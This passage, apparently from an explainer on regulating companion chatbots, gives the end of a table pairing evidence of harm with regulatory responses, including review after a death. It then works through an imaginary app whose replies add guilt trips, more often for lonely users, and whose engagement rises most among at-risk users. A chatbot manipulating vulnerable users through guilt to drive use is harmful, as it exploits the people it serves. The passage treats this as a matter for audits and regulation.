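| No evidence on harm, only a bad audit | Yes | Require the company to correct the replies and re-analyse its A/B tests |
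| A death or near-death in which the chatbot's replies may have played a part | Yes or no | Correct the behaviour at once and begin an independent review |

The imaginary app falls in the second row. Its small trial found an effect of 8 ± 5.6 points. Its audit found that the design added more guilt trips for lonely users than for sociable ones, and in its A/B test, use rose more among at-risk users than among others. The regulator would make the neutral version the default for at-risk users and order a trial with 2,300 people in each group. A result of 8 ± 2.1 would move the app to the first row, while the regulator would lift the restriction if the result were 2 ± 2.
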